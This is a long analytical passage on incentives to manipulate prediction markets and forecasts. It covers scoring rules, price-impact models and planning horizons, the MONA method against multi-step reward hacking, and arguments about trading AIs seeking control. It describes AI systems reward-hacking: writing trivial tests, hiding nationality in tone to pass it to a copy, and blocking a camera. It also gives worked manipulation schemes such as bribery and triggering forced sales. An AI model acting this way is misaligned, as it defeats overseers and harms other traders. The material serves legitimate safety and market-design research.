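Market scoring rules connect accuracy scores to trading profits. Robin Hanson, who introduced them, described them in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) as a way to elicit estimates from individuals or groups. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) explains that a dealer can implement any strictly proper market scoring rule by selling ordinary contracts that pay $1. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who raises the price from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 if the event happens and loses 1.61 if it does not. Buying about 2.2 contracts at an average price of $0.73 produces the same gain or loss.

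Consider a trader who holds nothing, knows the true probability *q*, and faces a market price of *p*. Under the Brier rule, the trader does best to move the price to *q*. The trader's own expected loss is then *q*(1 − *q*), while the old price has an expected loss of (*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The uncertainty in the event cancels, leaving an expected profit of

(*q* − *p*)².

The trader's profit equals the market's error. If the price is 0.5, secretly moving the event's probability to 0.9 or 0.1 before trading earns the trader 0.16, the same amount the forecaster gained. But if the price is 0.9 and correct, secretly lowering the probability to 0.5 also earns the trader 0.16, even though it makes the event as unpredictable as possible. A forecaster scored on accuracy would lose 0.16 from the same change.

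A similar result holds for a trader who wants an account to grow over many bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. If *q* is above *p*, a Kelly bettor spends a share (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth on Yes contracts. Their wealth is then multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not. If *q* is below *p*, the bettor buys No contracts and the same two multiples apply. The expected growth in log wealth is therefore

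*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The bettor's expected log growth is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. At a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.9, the bettor stakes 80% of their wealth, ending with 1.8 times their original wealth if they win and 0.2 times if they lose. The expected log growth is 0.37. A more cautious bettor who stakes half as much expects 0.25, so caution reduces the reward for influence but doesn't remove it.

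The table compares the gains from changing an event's probability, assuming the market price was correct before the change and does not respond to it. The forecaster and the trader without a position act after the change, while the holder bought before it.

| Change in probability | Forecaster: reduction in Brier loss | Holder of 1,000 Yes contracts | Trader with no position: expected log growth |
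|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.16 | +$400 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.16 | −$400 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.08 | +$90 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | −0.16 | −$400 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 0 | −$800 | 1.76 |

A trader with no position gains most by overturning a near-certainty, because contracts on the unlikely side are cheap. This trader gains very little from small changes. Moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.0002 to expected log growth, about 1/1,800 of what moving it to 0.9 adds. For a trader who already holds a position, the move to 0.51 is worth 1/40 as much as the move to 0.9.

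The trader's preferences change after buying. A Kelly bettor who has staked 80% of their wealth on Yes will be nine times as rich if the event happens as if it does not, and so has a strong reason to make it happen. Secrecy matters only until the bet is in place. The bettor's expected growth is zero if other traders notice the interference before then and move *p* to the new *q*, but the bettor loses nothing if they notice afterwards.

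Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, over a series of events, the growth in a Kelly bettor's log wealth equals the market's total log loss minus the bettor's own. The bettor therefore profits by forecasting more accurately than the market. Hudson's zero-sum scoring also rewards forecasters for being more accurate than their rivals, yet it removes the reward for steering people towards predictable outcomes. The difference is that Hudson assumes the rivals all know the true probabilities. The log-growth formula likewise gives zero when the market price follows the true probability.

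Secret influence violates that assumption. Suppose two forecasters under zero-sum Brier scoring both plan to report 0.5, but one secretly raises the event's probability to 0.9 and reports 0.9. That forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 and the other's is 0.25, so the one who interfered expects to receive 0.16. Zero-sum scoring cancels the reward for making an event more predictable when every forecaster can see the change, but it still rewards private knowledge, including knowledge of one's own interference. Hudson's theorem does not cover this case, because its forecasters affect the outcome only by influencing the principal's choice of action.

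A trader's wealth cannot keep growing at these rates. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' model, the market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose a trader who has secretly raised a probability to 0.9 owns half the money in the market, while everyone else believes 0.5. The price is then 0.7, and the trader's expected log growth is 0.12, down from 0.37 at a price of 0.5. A trader who starts with 1% of the money can add at most ln 100, or 4.6, to their log wealth, because they would then own all the money. Each trader in the model ignores their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic for a trader who owns half the money.

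### Price impact as a cost

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) sets out the standard model of a trader who takes into account how their own orders move the price. An insider knows what a share will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price to the share's expected value given that sum. Net buying suggests that the insider has good news, so the dealer raises the price by an amount λ for each net share bought.

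If the share is worth *d* more than its current price and the insider buys *x* shares, the insider's expected profit is

*x*(*d* − λ*x*).

The term λ*x*² is the cost of the insider's price impact. The most profitable order is *d*/(2λ), half the size at which price impact would eliminate the profit. If the share is worth $10 more than its price and λ is $0.50, the insider buys 10 shares, raises the price by $5 on average, and expects a profit of $50. An order for 20 shares would raise the price by $10 on average and leave no expected profit.

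In equilibrium, λ is half the standard deviation of the share's value divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If the standard deviation of those orders doubles, λ halves, and the insider's order and expected profit both double. This is why the insider hides orders among those of the noise traders. Over many rounds of trading, the insider also spreads the orders out, so the price approaches the true value gradually.

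The insider does not want to move the price. While buying, the insider wants it to stay low, and afterwards the price no longer matters, because the shares will pay what they are truly worth. The same is true of anyone who holds a prediction-market contract until settlement, provided that the contract pays according to the event and the price does not affect the event. Such a trader's buying does push the price towards the truth, but the trader does not want this side effect.

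### Profitable round trips

A trader who plans to sell before settlement cares about the price at the time of sale. Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl (2004) asked when a trader could profit from price impact alone, without any information about what the asset is worth. They looked for a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that begins and ends with no position, that had a positive expected cash flow.

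Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, use a model in which the trader places a series of orders. An order of size *v* is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. It has two effects:

- The trader pays or receives the current price plus κ*v*. This is the temporary impact, which affects only that order.
- The market price then shifts by *f*(*v*) for all later orders. This is the permanent impact.

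Random shocks also move the price, but they average zero and so drop out of the expected cash flow, which is

−Σ *f*(*v*) × (sum of all later orders) − κ Σ *v*².

The first term is positive when purchases raise the price before the trader sells. The second is the cost of temporary impact.

Suppose that permanent impact is linear, so that *f*(*v*) = θ*v*. The first term is then −θ times the sum of the products of all pairs of orders. In a round trip the orders add up to zero, so the square of their total is also zero. That square equals Σ*v*² plus twice the sum of the pair products, which means that the pair products add up to −½Σ*v*². The expected cash flow is therefore

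(θ/2 − κ) Σ *v*².

Under linear impact, the sequence of the orders makes no difference. No round trip is profitable if κ is at least θ/2, but every round trip is profitable if κ is smaller, even buying one share and selling it straight back. This implausible result arises because the model applies each order's permanent impact only to later orders. The boundary, κ = θ/2, corresponds to the price climbing steadily by θ*v* while an order goes through, so that the average price paid is θ*v*/2 above the starting price.

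In this boundary case, θ = 1, κ = 0.5 and the price starts at 100. A trader buys 4 shares in 16 equal orders of 0.25, then sells all 4 at once. Under linear impact, each purchase raises the price by 0.25, so the price reaches 104 and the trader pays an average of 102 per share. The sale has a temporary impact of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the trader also receives 102 per share and makes no profit.

Now suppose that an order of size *v* permanently moves the price by √*v*. Each purchase of 0.25 raises the price by 0.5, until it reaches 108. The trader has paid an average of 103.875 per share and sells at 108 − 2 = 106, for a profit of 4 × 2.125 = 8.5.

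The trader profits because many small orders move the price more than one large order of the same total size. The 16 purchases raise the price by 8, but the sale of the same 4 shares lowers it by only 2, so the price ends at 106 although the trader holds nothing. A trader who instead bought the 4 shares at once and sold them in 16 pieces would lose 15.5. As the number of shares increases, the cost of temporary impact grows faster than the gain. With the same pattern of orders, buying 9 shares gives the highest profit, about 14.3, and buying 16 shares earns nothing.

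Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large body of research finding that an individual trade's impact does grow less than proportionally with its size. But the profitable round trip also requires each small order's impact to last and other traders not to respond. If 16 small orders permanently moved the price four times as far as one order of the same total size, other traders would have an obvious pattern to exploit. The example shows that a trader can profit from pure price manipulation, but not that real markets offer the opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues' main experiment, which tests whether a learning system can find such round trips, appears later with the other simulations.

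Traders cannot make this kind of profit from Manifold's automated dealer, described earlier, because its prices depend only on its current stocks of Yes and No shares. Without fees, a trader who spends 100 units on Yes shares and immediately sells them back receives exactly 100, however they divide the orders. A round trip makes money only if other traders push the price further before the trader sells.

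In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, after someone pushes the price up, traders whose beliefs have not changed enough to match it tend to think it is too high and bet against it. In their experiment, prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and in markets that also existed on another platform, where people could check a second estimate.

Imitation by other traders helps a manipulator. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a wealthy trader with a mistaken valuation shifts the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The shift is larger and lasts longer if other traders follow the price or are slow to learn. This wealthy trader has no plan to resell at a profit, but the other traders' behaviour would also help someone who did, such as the speculator in Allen and Gale's model.

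### Moving a price to gain on another contract

A trader has a much simpler reason to move a price if the payout of a second contract depends on it. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analysed this scheme in 1992 for futures contracts that settle in cash. The trader first takes a position in the futures, then moves the price that determines their payout by trading the underlying asset in the spot market, where people buy and sell it for immediate delivery.

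For example, suppose a trader holds futures that gain $2,000 for every $1 rise in a share's price at settlement. Each share the trader buys raises the price by $0.001, and the price falls back after settlement. Buying 1,000 shares just before settlement raises the price by $1. The trader overpays by $0.50 per share on average and so loses $500 on the shares, but gains $2,000 on the futures. The most profitable purchase is 2,000 shares, for a net gain of $2,000. If the futures position were twice as large, the most profitable purchase would double and the net gain would quadruple.

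This trader trades in order to move the price, whereas price impact reduces the profit of Kyle's insider. The scheme works even if the price recovers immediately after settlement. Position limits in the spot market alone may not prevent it, because the size of the incentive depends on the trader's position in the other market.

Outside stakes can take forms other than financial contracts. For example, politicians have bet on themselves in the hope of appearing more likely to win. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study traders with a stake in a decision that someone will base on the market's forecast. They find that such stakes harm the market's ability to combine information under some conditions but not others.

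A prediction-market contract on an asset's price pays all or nothing. It might pay $1 if Bitcoin is above a stated level, called the strike, at a stated time. The trader's gain from pushing the asset's price is again *N*(*q*′ − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the price finishes above the strike. A small push can change this probability a lot when the price is close to the strike, but hardly at all when it is far away. Because the event depends on a market price, anyone who can place a large enough order can influence it.

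Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, model such a contract with Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin market in mind. In their numerical example, an asset is worth either +1 or −1, the strike is 0, and each ordinary spot order has a 30% chance of coming from someone who knows the value. A manipulator who knows nothing about the value pays $0.50 for a contract that pays $1 if the settlement price is above 0. One ordinary spot order then arrives. If it is a purchase, the price rises to 0.3, the contract is sure to pay, and the manipulator does nothing. If it is a sale, the price falls to −0.3, and the contract will pay nothing unless the manipulator buys the asset.

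If the spot dealer suspected nothing, that purchase would bring the price back to 0. The settlement price includes a little random noise, so the contract would then pay half the time. The purchase would add $0.50 to the contract's expected value at an expected cost of $0.30, for a net gain of $0.20. But the dealer knows that some late purchases come from manipulators, so he raises the price less. In equilibrium, the manipulator makes about 4% of contract purchases. A late purchase then raises the price only to −0.03, the contract pays 37% of the time, and the net gain is about $0.10, half what it would be if the dealer suspected nothing.

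The manipulator therefore does best by entering the market only occasionally, so that late purchases still move the price. This requires considering how their own behaviour affects the dealer's expectations. A manipulator who took the dealer's prices as given would enter more and more often until the profit was gone.

Ordinary contract buyers bear the loss in this model. They also pay $0.50, but their contracts pay out only 47% of the time because the spot dealer now discounts every late purchase, including honest ones. Uninformed holders of the derivative also lose in Kumar and Seppi's model, but the spot price remains as informative as before. In Dai and colleagues' model, the spot price becomes less informative, partly because the manipulator's orders mix with those of people who know the asset's value.

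Settling on an average price makes the scheme less profitable. If the contract uses the average over 60 seconds, a push that lasts for the final ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much as it would if the contract settled on the final price. A longer contract also helps, because more ordinary trading affects the price before settlement and fewer outcomes are close enough for a single push to decide.

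## Theory: planning horizon, long-run returns and available actions

The calculations so far concern one event, or one scheme that ends at settlement. A trader who stays in the market may also profit from a single action across many later contracts. Whether a score rewards such an action depends on the planning horizon, which is how far into the future an action's consequences count towards the score used to select or reinforce it.

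### Counting later profits

Discounted profit is the sum of the profits from successive periods, with less weight on later ones. If the profit in period *t* is *R*ₜ and the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the sum is

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

A trader with a discount factor of 0 values only the first profit, while one with a factor of 1 values all profits equally. Terminal wealth is the value of a trader's account on a fixed end date.

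Suppose a trader pays a groundskeeper $300 to favour one team for ten successive matches, which raises the team's probability of winning each match by 0.05. The trader holds 1,000 Yes contracts on each win, and the first set settles immediately. The payment adds 1,000 × 0.05 = $50 to the expected payout of each set. If the trader counts only the first set, the gross gain is $50 and the net loss is $250. With a discount factor of 0.9 per match, the gross gain is 50 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about $326, which leaves $26 after the cost. Without discounting, the gross gain is $500 and the net gain is $200. The trader breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.88.

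These figures hold only if the prices the trader pays do not already reflect the act. If other traders notice after three matches and raise the price of later contracts by $0.05, the gross gain stops at $150 and the act loses money over any planning horizon. The trader could avoid this risk by buying all ten positions before paying the groundskeeper, but that would tie up $5,000 at $0.50 a contract.

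Delay also reduces the discounted gain. If every contract settled one period later, the gross gain at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall to $293, less than the act costs. Auction designers use the same principle. They often process bids in batches or after a delay to limit manipulation by bidders who look ahead, as *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes.

A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Suppose the trader in the example will certainly pay a $250 fine thirty periods after the first match. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fine counts for about $11, and the trader still gains $15 by acting. Without discounting, the trader loses $50. A trader who looks moderately far ahead therefore has a reason to act, but one who counts only the first match or counts all periods equally does not. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small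 decision problem with the same pattern, in which one action is best at very low and very high discount factors and another is best in between.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if a system receives a single success-or-failure reward on a fixed date, discounting does not change which strategy is best, because it multiplies every strategy's reward by the same factor. The same reasoning applies to a trading system's final account value, so a designer cannot make the system short-sighted by discounting that value. But if the episode ends as soon as the system succeeds, for example when its account first doubles, discounting favours strategies that succeed sooner.

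### What preparation is worth

When later profits count, an action can be worth taking because it makes a later action more profitable. Buying a position is the simplest case. Buying a thousand Yes contracts at a fair price has no expected profit on its own, but holding them makes the $300 bribe in the earlier example worth paying.

Capital is valuable because the cost of an act is often fixed while the gain grows with the size of the account. A Kelly bettor's log wealth after ten bets is the starting log wealth plus the log growth from each bet. The bettor can therefore choose each bet without looking ahead, as long as no bet or other action changes later opportunities.

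The groundskeeper's help does change them. If the price is $0.50 and the true probability is 0.55, the bettor's expected log growth is 0.005 per match, or 0.05 over ten matches. Paying $300 for the help is then worthwhile for a bettor with more than about $6,100. If only the first match counted, the bettor would need about $60,000. This calculation assumes the bettor's own orders do not move the price, which becomes less realistic as the account grows.

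An expert can sometimes profit by staying silent, depending on how information arrives. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who forecasts a number, *x*, under a market scoring rule. Each signal equals *x* + ε or *x* − ε with equal probability. One signal is not enough to work out *x*, but anyone who sees two different signals can average them to find it exactly. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday.

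If the expert reveals the first signal on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public will know *x* on Monday, leaving nothing for the expert to add. If the expert says nothing, there is a 75% chance that by Tuesday the three signals are not all the same, and the expert can then announce *x* and earn the score for the whole improvement in the forecast. Under the log score, the expert does better to wait, and so gains by withholding the signal despite having no influence on *x*. Proper scoring rules therefore guarantee honesty only for a forecaster who ignores how today's report affects tomorrow's score.

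Ban's main remedy is to pay less for later forecasts. He proves that, under mild conditions, a steep enough discount makes prompt, honest reporting the best strategy. The remedy fails when the signals are exactly related given the outcome, as they are in this example.

A reputation is useful to a forecaster whose readers act on the forecasts. In an earlier example, publishing a forecast of *p* made the true probability 0.36 + 0.4*p*, and the best report had an expected Brier loss of 0.232. If readers responded twice as strongly, making the probability 0.12 + 0.8*p*, the best report would be 1. The event would happen 92% of the time, and the expected loss would fall to 0.08. A forecaster scored over many events therefore has a reason to build a trusting audience, perhaps by forecasting honestly at first. A trader can also benefit from a reputation, as the uninformed speculator does in Allen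 and Gale's model.

This preparation is profitable only if the trader is still in the market later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) accounts for the risk of removal by multiplying the discount factor by the probability of surviving each period. In the ten-match example, if the exchange has a 10% chance of expelling the trader after each match, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.81. The gross gain falls from $326 to about $231, and the act is no longer profitable. A trader with a long horizon would therefore gain from reducing this risk. That could mean hiding manipulation or avoiding it, depending on how much honest trading is worth and how likely the exchange is to detect manipulation.

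### Tracing incentives through a causal diagram

Causal influence diagrams can separate the effect of the planning horizon from that of the available actions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that the 2019 definition by Everitt and colleagues overstates the incentives that shape behaviour, because it includes changes the system cannot make.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) propose a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable if, for each of its best decisions, giving that variable alone the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score.

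In the ten-match example, arrows run from the payment to all ten matches, but if the objective counts only the first contract, only the first match has an arrow to the score. Shortening the horizon removes arrows into the score, and restricting the system's actions removes arrows out of the decision. Either change can break a path from the decision to the score, but may leave others intact.

A short planning horizon does not remove the incentive to influence an outcome when the gain is immediate. If the groundskeeper charged $40 instead of $300, the act would gain $10 on the first match alone. The forecaster who reports 0.8 when the honest answer is 0.6 also gains on that forecast, without considering any later one.

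A long horizon cannot create influence if no available action affects the outcome. If the payment did not change the probability of any match, it would be worth no more over ten matches than over one. *Performative Power* (2022) uses "steering" to mean a firm's choice of predictions that change how people behave. *Performative Prediction* explains that a firm's performative power, a measure of how much its choices can change people's behaviour, limits what it can gain by steering. A firm with no such power can only adapt to current conditions. Competition reduces this power, and in one model, two platforms that offer perfect substitutes are enough to reduce it to zero.

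A designer listing a system's available actions has to include indirect ones. A system that can only publish text might persuade a reader to place an order or pay a bribe. A longer planning horizon gives such indirect actions more time to produce a return.

The diagrams show whether a path exists, but not how strong the incentive is, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge. The diagrams also omit the incentive's direction. A forecaster and a holder of Yes contracts can have identical diagrams, with a path from an outside act through the event to the score, although only the holder prefers one outcome. The diagram for Kyle's insider has a path from orders through the price to profit, even though moving the price costs the insider money.

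A designer can sometimes remove a system's incentive to influence people by changing how it is scored. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which it can increase by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Changing opinions then no longer improves the score, provided that the model has not learned from users whose opinions the system had already changed.

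### Three objectives and three action spaces

The table applies this reasoning to the three objectives defined at the start. In the first row, even a system that cannot publish its forecast gives it to whoever does the scoring. "Outside" means acting on the event or its measurement.

| Objective | Publish only | Trade only | Trade and act outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate prediction loss | Yes, if readers' responses affect the outcome. The score improves when the outcome becomes more predictable in either direction. | Only if the price affects the event or is itself what the system forecasts. Trading profit does not count. | Yes, if the act affects the outcome in time to be scored. Again, either direction can help. |
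| Profit per trade | No, if the system has no position, because it has no profit to raise. If it starts with one, it gains from forecasts that help that position. | Usually no, if contracts pay according to the event, because price impact is a cost. Yes, if the price affects the payout or the trader can sell after raising it. | Yes, if the act raises the payout of the trade that the score counts. The position determines the direction. |
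| Long-run portfolio return | No, if the system has no account. If it has one, it gains from helpful forecasts and from a larger audience. | Yes in the same cases as for a single trade, and also when a loss on one order raises the profit on another. | Yes, in favour of existing positions, or in either direction before the market reacts and the trader bets. Preparation also has value. |

A system scored on how accurately it forecasts a share's closing price could raise its score by placing orders that hold the price at the forecast. The orders might lose a great deal of money, but the losses would not affect the score.

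In the middle row, the result depends on which profits the designer counts together. In the earlier futures example, the trader loses $2,000 on shares to gain $4,000 on futures. If a system learns from each trade's own profit, the share purchase scores −$2,000 and training discourages it. If the system learns from the change in the whole account's value, the same purchase scores +$2,000. The scheme is over within minutes, so this difference comes from how profits are grouped, not from a longer planning horizon.

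### Three meanings of "horizon"

The reward horizon is the period over which consequences count towards the score, which was 57 days for the account values in *Prediction Arena*.

The training episode is the period within which an action's consequences can affect whether training reinforces it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the "incentivized episode". If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it cannot penalise a model for neglecting consequences more than six months away. The episode can be much shorter than the training run. If each update depends only on what happens in the ten minutes after an action, the episode is ten minutes long.

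The third meaning is how far ahead the system itself looks when it chooses an action. Suppose developers train a language model on the profit of single trades, and a customer then tells it to maximise a year's return. In training, the payment to the groundskeeper would have scored −$250, because only the first match counted. A model that followed the customer's instruction and reasoned about all ten matches would expect the payment to gain $200. It might refuse for other reasons, but the short training episode alone would not stop it from calculating this gain.

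Training on short episodes does not necessarily favour short-term goals. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model with a longer-term goal can sometimes earn more reward within the episode than a model with a shorter-term one, and that developers may look for training methods that make this happen. Selection among whole systems, mentioned earlier, can also reward consequences beyond the episode.

### Limiting the horizon while keeping foresight

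A system that ignores the future would be safer in some respects but often useless, because it would never spend money on research that pays off next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

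MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that a MONA system has an instrumental control incentive over its present situation, immediate reward and approval, but not over later situations or rewards. In the ten-match example, the payment would immediately lose $250 ($50 − $300), so it would be worth making only if the overseer approved of it. The system would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about what the payment was for.

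Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, none of which involved trading. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for valid tests and for code that passed them, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led it to write very simple tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of high-quality ones.
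- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this.
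- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With a one-step horizon and good approval scores, it pushed in one box as intended.

The drawback of MONA is that it cannot be expected to find good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. As an example of such a strategy, Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. In the loan task, the MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, while the ordinary model scored higher by using it. In Camera Dropbox, when the approval scores were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a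 horizon brought back the hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. The drawback could be especially serious for a trading system, because other traders may already have acted on any opportunity that an overseer can easily recognise.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could still write code that returned the expected answer to each test. A bribe that recovers its cost on the current contract is also a single-step hack.

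The protection also depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval score. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model being trained learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary, so the hack returned. They warn that using prediction market prices as approval scores could cause a similar failure. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, but the overseer couldn't tell from the price whether the system had earned that reward properly.

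Later work has begun to test less reliable overseers. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) first checked the released results for agents trained with a neural network. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval scores with estimates from simple models trained on examples of intended and hacking behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack it. The training runs also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

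In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a review of Google DeepMind's safety research, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still present MONA as a way to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks that an overseer cannot detect. Heath suggests testing it on simulated trading systems that are rewarded for high returns at low measured risk. Such a system could learn to make steady small gains while building up a hidden exposure to a rare, very large loss. The risk monitor would correspond to the camera, and a position that lowers measured risk while raising true risk would correspond to the box that blocks it.

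## Theory: what the argument that market optimisers will seek control assumes

Some people who worry about AI argue that a capable enough market optimiser will try to gain power over whatever determines its score, unless its designers prevent it. This claim is stronger than any result so far.

Some people who make this argument regard algorithmic trading as a more realistic example of the danger than the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Trading firms can afford the most advanced AI and have strong reasons to use it. A trading system also benefits from understanding almost anything that moves prices, and money made through manipulation counts towards a profit target like any other money. Sceptics reply that a very capable system could earn more by founding a company than by trading, but a trading system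 that did this would already have gone well beyond trading. They also say that the fastest kinds of trading leave no time for a large model to run, but a slow model can design the fast algorithms.

Hall (2024) gives a more specific warning in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the stability of the financial system. He imagines two future trading systems built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are really worth and trades when the price is different. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do. If an asset is already cheap but Flo predicts more selling, it sells, which pushes the price further from its fair value. A sudden imbalance between buyers and sellers hurts Val but can be profitable for Flo. Hall worries that Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the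 largest profits, and so act to make shocks worse.

For example, suppose a fund must sell its shares if the price falls to $95, and its sales would push the price down to $90. A trader can borrow and sell at most 1,000 shares, which lowers the price by $1. When the price is $100, the trader cannot trigger the fund's sales. If bad news takes the price to $96, the trader can trigger them by selling 1,000 shares at an average of $95.50. The trader can then buy back 1,000 shares at an average of $90.50, making a profit of $5,000. Without the fund, the trader would buy back at $95.50 and make nothing. The incentive appears only after the bad news, which fits Hall's point that a tendency to amplify shocks might stay hidden on a normal day.

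The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) repeats the warning on behalf of the whole committee and adds that such behaviour might emerge without the people in charge of the system intending it or being aware of it. Both documents describe a possible future. Hall said he did not see these risks in the 2024 market, and the 2025 report found that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Hall also points out that human traders already have the same incentive, which British regulators address with rules against market abuse.

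The Bank has continued to study the subject. In a letter of April 2026, it told a parliamentary committee that it was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on markets and the economy, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), an account of the Bank's latest stability report, highlights two AI risks, cyber attacks and high share valuations.

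Neither Hall nor the 2025 report predicts that trading systems will seek control, meaning general power that would help with many different outcomes. Amplifying a shock could harm a whole economy, but it is still local manipulation, because the trader needs only to move one price at the right moment.

### Six premises

The table sets out what the argument assumes. Local manipulation depends on fewer of these premises, and usually on weaker versions of them.

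| Premise | What would make it false | Does local manipulation need it? | Does control-seeking need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score depends on a price or event that something can change. | The events are already over, or nothing can affect them. | Yes, for one price, event or measurement. | Yes, for many of them. |
| 2. The system can take an action that changes it. | Its outputs reach nobody before the event, and it cannot trade or act elsewhere. | Yes, but one effective action is enough. | Yes, including ways to gain money, access or influence that work on many events. |
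| 3. Training or planning credits that action with the better score. | Training uses only past events, and the system does not plan around its own effects. | Yes, for the current score. | Yes, usually across many later scores. |
| 4. The system pursues the score in use. | It learned only to report its best estimate, or it follows rules against interference. | Not always, because a habit that training reinforced is enough. | Yes, persistently and in new situations. |
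| 5. The gain exceeds the cost. | Detection or rivals make the act unprofitable, or better forecasting earns more. | Yes, for one act. | Yes, for a long effort that people may resist. |
| 6. Gains keep growing as control widens. | The score has a ceiling, or the money available in the market runs out. | No. | Yes. |

### Manipulating a single outcome

Local manipulation does not require a profit objective or a long-term reward. Suppose a system holds no contracts and will receive a Brier score for only one forecast, whether a city's official temperature will pass 30°C tomorrow. The probability is 0.5. If the system can persuade someone to warm the thermometer enough to guarantee a reading above 30°C, it can report a probability of 1 and lower its expected loss from 0.25 to zero.

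The system could influence events even without having a good score as its goal. If developers train it on live events and reinforce the messages that came before good scores, they may reinforce messages that happened to make events more predictable. The system could then keep sending such messages without planning to influence anything.

Wider control is harder to justify by the reward from a single market. Suppose lasting influence over the city's weather stations would cost $50,000 in bribes. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 each gains at most $500 from turning a probability of 0.5 into a certainty, and would need 100 such markets to break even. The trader therefore has a reason to pay the bribes only if its objective counts profits from many later markets, or if it holds more than 100,000 such contracts in one market.

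### What training on past events prevents

Training only on past events, as with *AlphaBet*, never rewards a forecaster for influencing events. This is a good reply to the worry that ordinary training will teach a forecaster to manipulate, but a weaker one to Hudson's suggestion that the incentive might return through search, selection, generalisation or training methods other than gradient descent.

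A forecaster trained on historical data can learn how people respond to forecasts, for example from records of warnings about banks and the withdrawals that followed. If it then searches for the report with the best expected score, it may choose an exaggerated warning, as in the bank-run example, even though its training never rewarded that choice. Designers could prevent this by making the search treat the event's probability as fixed while it compares reports.

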